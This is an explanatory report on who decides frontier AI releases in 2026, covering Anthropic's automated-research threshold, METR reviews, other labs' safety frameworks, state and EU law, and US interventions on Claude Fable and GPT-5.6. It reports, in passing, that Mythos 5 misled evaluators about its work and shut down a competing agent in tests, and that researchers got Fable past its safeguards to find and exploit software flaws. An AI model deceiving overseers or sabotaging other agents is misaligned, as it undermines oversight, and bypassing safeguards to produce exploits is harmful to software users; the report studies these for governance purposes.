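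### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In a document for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a registration statement disclosing its finances and risks. The announcement appeared in the second amendment to that statement, filed on 10 November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

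A company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think they can do yet. Or the pace of AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires three things:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
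- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computers.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate of AI progress is harder than it sounds, because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make it three times as effective, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Over two such years it grows 81-fold, so doubling the rate means achieving 81-fold growth in one year. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

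Anthropic reached its determination in stages. In its original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it amended the filing to add that it had already missed one until afterwards. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that, in the same amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Anthropic had met the threshold eight days after that amendment.

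Disclosing a risk in a filing like this helps protect a company if investors later sue, so Anthropic had a legal reason to report bad news early. But it also had a commercial reason to sound powerful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, with Anthropic losing to its rivals if it fails at this. The filing doesn't specify which future models are involved, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

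METR, which had seen more of the evidence, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

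According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in its wider investigation that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Waiting for better data would also take too long, because benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is done. Anthropic was therefore right to take expectations into account.

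Anthropic's plans don't require it to slow down now that the threshold has been met. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its own attacks on its safeguards. It must report its progress, subject to outside review.

The old policy would have required more once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was its lower threshold for automated research. Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to make the case. Anthropic had by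 then promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models, so it had not ignored the problem, but it had replaced the requirement just as it was losing the ability to show that the requirement didn't apply.

It is also unclear whether the November determination requires a full outside review. The review requirement covers a heavily redacted report about a *model* that crosses the threshold, whereas the determination concerned the company's overall pace. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that the model probably had not met the threshold. A company could meet the threshold, based on expectations, months before any model triggered the review.

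Anthropic did slow down later that month. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said general releases of new frontier models would wait until the company was better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker, which quotes the announcement, adds that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay weakens the argument that no company can slow down alone, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause. The executives also chose the delay using their own judgement, not because their policy required it, so they can end it the same way.

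### METR's review of the August report

The August Risk Report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. It rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

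Anthropic argued for its rating with a series of claims, much like a safety case. It claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considered more likely.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

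That last doubt matters most to readers who rely on the report. If Anthropic's methods would probably produce a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, readers learn little from the rating, just as they would from a pass on the weaker of Heron's two tests. A reader of the August report can still believe that the risk was low, but that belief has to rest on a separate judgement about what the models could do.

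A judgement that depends on a model's limited capability also goes out of date quickly. The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review came out 97 days later. By 9 November Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, and the next day it announced that it expected research to accelerate dramatically. The directors and trustees would do well to ask which claim in each report the rating depends on, and whether that claim will still be true of the next model.

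A further disadvantage for public readers is that Anthropic withheld material that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its November review, METR also found that the public report understated how much AI was speeding up research. Both omissions made Anthropic's position look better than it was. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both, since details of its monitoring could help someone evade it and details of its research could help competitors.

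For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto or redact their findings. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had begun the review before Anthropic offered outside evaluators closer access.

### Who can remove the decision-makers

The trust can't overrule Amodei's approval of a Risk Report. If it loses confidence in the executives, its strongest remedy is to change the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, states that after the share sale the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

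Ordinary shareholders will have very little influence. Anthropic's seven founders will jointly control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Other investors won't be able to outvote them, whether they object to a costly delay or think the company is reckless. Amodei is one of these founders and a director. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is also a founder and chairs the board.

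The arrangement ends if too many founders leave. If fewer than three remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share lapses, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks the trust is better suited to overseeing a company than to judging AI safety.

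Until then, by thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Employees will hold special shares that carry votes on a few matters, mostly in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff may therefore be able to use their votes to help reverse a decision they oppose, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave.

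## Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI: what their written rules say about who decides

Anthropic names the two executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and OpenAI gives the decision to its chief executive. Google leaves it to "the appropriate governance function". Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), some releases can go ahead only after this function finds the residual risk acceptable. The framework's three-sentence section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined", but it doesn't define them or identify the function.

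Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published frameworks. The table compares all five. "Not stated" means the company's text contains no answer.

| Company and edition | Receives test results | Recommends | Approves | Can veto | Rules before public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | The unnamed governance function | Not stated | The same function | Nobody else stated | High-risk internal deployment needs approval for some dangers, but not for misuse |
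| Amazon, February 2025 | Senior vice president for the model, chief security officer and legal counsel | Not stated | Senior leadership | Not stated | No stated conditions for halting development |
| Meta, second edition | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated, though several teams review the residual risk | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the director alone | Not stated | Regular assessment of the risks of internal use |
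| Microsoft, 2025 | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | The same executives or delegates | Not stated | Stated conditions for halting development |
| xAI, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No stated conditions for halting development |

The entries on halting development come from METR's December 2025 survey. Microsoft and xAI have since published new editions of their rules, but their rows describe the editions in force at the time of the survey.

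One useful requirement in Microsoft's 2025 edition was that the executives who approved a model also had to satisfy themselves that staff had tried in good faith to find out what it could do. Under that rule, Heron's chief executive would have had to ask about the ten days of testing. But the executives could delegate the decision, so their titles don't necessarily show who made it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's newer document, keeps a section on the deployment decision and adds loss of control to the dangers it sets thresholds for.

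xAI wrote in 2025 that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for its main areas of risk. That would make somebody responsible for each danger, but it doesn't settle who approves a release. xAI also described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which left it free not to use them. A new framework from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June.

METR listed twelve companies that had published a framework. None were Chinese, so leading developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot had no comparable document on who decides.

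### Meta's two officers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the main roles to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. Together they rate how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Research and product teams then review the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

The framework is inconsistent about the next step. One section lets either officer approve the model, require more safeguards or ask for more tests. A later section requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The inconsistency may rarely matter, because a supervisor can usually overrule a subordinate. It would matter if the director wanted to stop a release that the Chief AI Officer supported, and neither section lets the director do so.

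Meta is developing a procedure that would let employees anonymously report suspected rule violations, including those by the Chief AI Officer. Every report would go to Meta's internal governance staff, the director and the Chief AI Officer, so the Chief AI Officer would receive complaints about their own conduct. Anthropic avoids this by sending complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

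Meta has a better rule for small trials. If a model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary safety assessment before trying it on a limited share of users. A rule like this would probably have covered Bing's test of GPT-4 in India, but it would not have covered the GPT-4o update, because flattery isn't one of the catastrophic risks in Meta's framework.

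Meta also promises to publish how much time and access its testers had, and to describe the internal process behind the recommendation to deploy the model. If Heron's developer kept such a promise, outsiders would learn about the shortened tests, though perhaps only at launch.

In the first edition, as quoted by METR, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the danger. The second edition replaces that promise with conditions for continuing, including that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It also widens the definition of a critical model. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, but now it can be enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. The new rule therefore applies to more models, but how much it restricts Meta depends on what level of risk the company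 finds acceptable.

### Amazon's go/no-go decision

Amazon set out its procedure in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Suppose Heron were an Amazon model and testers found that it had crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. They would report this to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The development team would add safeguards. Senior leadership would then review the evidence that the safeguards worked and decide whether to proceed.

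This procedure handles information well because the vice president and the security officer both receive the finding, so the vice president can't keep it from the security officer. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the booster managers heard the engineers' objection and decided for themselves whether to tell anyone above them.

Amazon's framework has no rule for what happens if the vice president thinks Heron's safeguards are good enough and the security officer doesn't. Senior leadership would presumably settle the disagreement, but the framework doesn't specify which leaders take part, whether the vice president helps judge his own model, or whether the leaders hear from the security officer directly.

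The leaders might never hear about the disagreement. The vice president could offer to start with fewer customers, and the security officer could drop the objection in return. That compromise might be sensible, but the leaders would receive a unanimous recommendation without knowing that their chief security officer had thought the safeguards inadequate. The lawyer in the group can explain the company's legal exposure but has no special knowledge of whether the safeguards work.

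Amazon uses the launch poll's phrase for a decision by a group of leaders, but it hasn't promised to hold a model on a single objection. It could let its security officer place a hold that the chief executive can overrule, as suggested for Heron's launch poll. An absolute veto would be riskier because the officer might use it too often, since people blame security officers for disasters but seldom for lost sales.

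A larger weakness is that the three officers get a report only if a test result is above the threshold. If Heron scored just below it in its shortened tests, the security officer might not learn of the result this way. METR found that Amazon had committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, but testers need enough time to do that. The security officer should therefore also get a report whenever the testers had less time than planned.

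### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a group of vetted cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. In October Google published the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as tests by outsiders.

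According to the executive summary of Google's report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a lower threshold for stealth, at which a model might evade human oversight. Google added safeguards in response.

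The quoted summary reveals much less about the decision. It goes from the test results to the statement that Google has "implemented mitigations" to keep the model safe to use, without disclosing who found the remaining risk acceptable, how large that risk was or whether anyone objected. In the shorter model card, Google states that attacks by its testers "satisfied required launch thresholds". So Google had set a standard in advance, which is good, but the phrase doesn't reveal what it was.

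Kavukcuoglu announced the model, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. They spoke for Google, but that does not show who approved the release.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined earlier release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Samadi argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets only "a summary of institutional judgement". Companies have some reason to leave steps out, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the job title of the person who approved the release.

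thezvi observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He has found the main laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Overall judgement is hard to avoid while tests are so imperfect. But it makes the identity of the judge more important, because a reader can't check the decision against a fixed rule.

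#### Argon inside Google

Google's engineers were already using Argon every day when the company announced it, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. They used it to debug programs, move large bodies of code and design algorithms. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google also planned to give its internal teams and trusted outside defenders a version without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

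Google's framework treats the dangers of internal use differently depending on their source. For misuse by people, it requires the governance function to accept the residual risk only before external deployment. Google reasons that background checks and access limits are enough to address the risk from its own staff. So even if Argon had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the misuse rules would not have required the function's approval before staff used the unrestricted version. There is a good case for letting defenders use that version, since they need to find flaws before attackers do. But under these rules, ordinary access controls would determine who could use a potentially dangerous tool.

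The rules are stricter for harm caused by the model itself. Once a model reaches the threshold for stealth, "high-risk" internal deployments also need the function's approval. Changing how data centres use memory looks like it could count as high-risk, but the Indian Express didn't report whether Google had classified it that way.

Google also considers marginal risk, so it can treat a release as adding little danger if a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Google's governance function weighs this argument as one of several factors, whereas Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a decision that depends heavily on it.

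### The December 2025 scores

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives each company a percentage score on each criterion. For each of these 780 scores, it quotes the relevant text, explains the reasoning and suggests an improvement.

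The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent overall and 20 percent for governance, which includes the rules on who decides and who checks them:

- On risk ownership, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 percent each. Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI were among the rest.
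- On audit, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.
- Challenge to management and board oversight had their own criteria. Stelling and colleagues concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent", and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion. If one company scored 75 percent on its risk officer and zero on audit, and another scored the reverse, each would average 37.5 percent but the ceiling would be 75. The actual ceiling for governance was 75 percent, 55 points above the median and the widest gap in the study. The ceiling for analysing and evaluating risk was only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance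 rules from older industries but still have to invent much of the science of measuring AI risk. If so, a company could fix its decision rules fairly easily.

How much the low scores matter depends partly on whether an AI developer should resemble a bank or a nuclear operator. The researchers took their standard from a proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is one of the study's six authors. The researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

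The study also rates only what companies have put in writing. A zero for audit means that the framework contains no commitment on auditing. Google and Amazon are large listed companies with internal auditors, whatever their AI frameworks contain. A company can also ignore excellent rules, or make careful decisions without written ones. Companies can rewrite their rules too. Less than three months after the study, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned the highest score.

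Several of the other documents have changed too. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, lists four versions of its framework since May 2024, the latest published four months after the study. Meta would probably score higher on risk ownership today because it now has a Director of Alignment and Risk. Google's score might rise less. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, praises its lower warning thresholds and stronger security standard but calls the new governance section "thin".

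## Legal duties, and the US government's part in two releases of 2026

Developers still write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's code of practice is more specific about who does what within a company.

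None of the three state laws lets an official block a release. In June 2026, the US government nevertheless used a letter about exports to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of everyone.

### What decision-makers must review, and who answers for it

| Law | What the company must review | Who is responsible | Can an official block a release? |
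|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Risk assessments and safeguards, when deciding on release or extensive internal use | The company, which designs its own governance | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | The company | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The company | No |
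| EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Whether the risk is acceptable, before further development, release or use | Several functions, from the board to internal audit | Not in advance, but the European Commission can require a withdrawal |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that a framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights.

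The statute doesn't define "extensively", and it requires a developer to describe its review but sets no standard for that review. Heron's developer could write in its framework that the chief executive decides after reading a summary from the safety committee. If she then approved Heron after reading a one-page summary, the company would have followed its framework. It would break the law if it then materially misled the public about the risk, for example by announcing that Heron had passed full testing.

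The company is liable for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The company's framework must describe its internal governance but doesn't have to name the person who approves a release.

SB 53's rules on employees' warnings are its most useful part for a board. Large developers must give their safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. Three months is a long time for a warning to reach the board, but managers can't choose to withhold it. OpenAI's directors had no channel like this in 2022, when one of them learned in a hallway that a safety review had been skipped.

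The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

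Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company carried out a review as described, which outsiders couldn't do when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But if the company had described a weak review, the audit might only confirm that staff had carried it out.

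#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society. Most of the main developers have agreed to do this by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), but Meta refused to sign. Signatories set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, and continue developing, selling or using a model only if it meets them. Each company chooses its own criteria and judges its own model against them. Under the Code, documentation should be more detailed where the risks are greater.

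The Code assigns responsibility more strictly than any of the state laws, and more concretely than Delaware's duty of board oversight. It separates the people who oversee systemic risk from those who manage it and those who check that the management works. Developers must designate at least one member of the management body to support and monitor the work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). That person may not also run the research or product business that creates the risk. At Amazon, where the senior vice president for a model helps decide whether it is safe, the rule would strengthen the chief security officer's position.

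Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed with each model and whether outsiders influenced the decision, but the public may get only a summary. The Office may therefore know which body at Google accepts the remaining risk, even though Google's published framework doesn't identify it.

xAI signed the safety chapter, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework did not explicitly define how the company reached deployment decisions. xAI had instead written that a model's benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". METR (2025) published a template framework that companies can copy. It marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53, and has a separate section on deciding whether to proceed.

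A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's permission. Once the model is on the market, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Act set these powers to start in August 2026.

### A voluntary federal review

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells federal agencies to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The review has three steps:

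- Agencies develop a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer together select the partners that will have early access.

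The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. Several news reports instead describe the 30 days as ending with the public release. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The order states that this part of it must not be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review, and the government intervened in both releases before that date.

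### Claude Fable: 18 days under export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in weeks of testing before the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials did not object when Anthropic told them it would release Fable.

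Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led it to disable both models.

The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises statements by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defending the government's actions. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, putting its product ahead of safety. He said the weakness made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

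#### The legal basis

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, in the United States or abroad. Commerce can send this kind of letter privately to a single company, and it takes effect immediately. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One restricts exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered people from every country and didn't specify the military-intelligence use of concern. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

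Both depend on whether using the model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights. A customer, however, sends a question and gets an answer without ever receiving the weights or the code. According to the Harvard essay, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that the mere possibility of access to technology isn't a release.

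Commerce could answer that a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a release, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, figure out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But to justify banning all foreign use on that ground, the government would have to show that Fable's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many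 members thought the existing rules didn't cover it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later, which left the question of its authority open.

#### What the government knew

The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the evaluation took place in another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences, did not have to agree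 to the letter.

Nobody has published that evaluation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, CAISI's findings alone seem unlikely to have justified the ban. Its researchers may have been more worried in June than after two weeks of testing, or Commerce may have relied mostly on Amazon's report.

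Anthropic also ran its own comparison and found that every model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration as Fable. If the comparison is fair, this is a good argument from marginal risk, because taking Fable offline would have denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and Amazon's researchers had seen only part of what a determined user might achieve.

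#### How it ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government more access to future models before release, prompt notice of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

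The dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what kind of weakness justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A score could serve as a decision trigger, but only if someone other than the developer calculated it, since Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the same finding was.

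### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology, then asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

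OpenAI told senior officials that it planned a limited release. On 24 June Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman and, according to The Decoder, warned him against going ahead until more agencies had approved it. Lutnick's own department had restricted Fable 12 days earlier without an interagency review.

The limited release began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but not that the government would have to approve each customer or that there would be only about 20. Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that the government had to approve them. The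 memo is probably the better guide to what happened, because Altman wrote it for the people who had to carry out the launch.

No agency cited a law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Executive Order 14409 offered a general basis for cooperation, but the review it called for didn't exist yet, and nobody had designated GPT-5.6 a covered model.

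The government had more information this time, or more of it is public. OpenAI had found that Sol, the model's strongest version, did not cross the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Sol could find flaws in web browsers and some of the pieces needed for an attack, but under test conditions it didn't assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos. Both assessments can be true, since a model can be far better than its predecessors and still fall short of OpenAI's threshold.

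CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official rejected that description in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

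A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Fable was under a formal licence requirement and GPT-5.6 wasn't. But a chief executive who had seen Fable become unavailable, and had then taken a call from Lutnick, could reasonably have concluded that she needed his permission.

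### Licensing without published rules

Critics of the federal review argue that it has the force of a licensing system without the usual rules on what needs a licence, how to get one and how to appeal. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the review "voluntary in form" but points to the considerable procedures behind it, including classified tests and a review period that the government manages.

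The critics' best evidence comes from Kessler. When he was asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. That makes refusal risky, whatever the order itself says. But Fable is the only known case in which the government used those tools on a model, and it acted because of a particular weakness, not because Anthropic had declined a review.

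*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) identifies gaps in the government's review framework. The government hasn't published which abilities make a model subject to review, and the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret. The order sets a 30-day limit but doesn't specify when the period starts or what happens when it ends. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody outside the government knew how it chose them. Developers have no defined way to appeal a decision. The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

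These gaps would affect Heron's developer well before launch. Before the company promised customers a date, its safety committee would need to know whether the NSA would designate Heron, but it couldn't work this out from a test score because the limit is classified. It might learn the answer by asking the government during development, which the order allows, but a change to the model could make the answer outdated.

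The government has a reasonable case for some review. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including the covered models. If defenders have a model a month before everyone else, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find with it. The administration also contrasts its approach with what it calls the top-down approach of the Biden years. It says it works "hand-in-hand" with industry, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation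 meant more national security.

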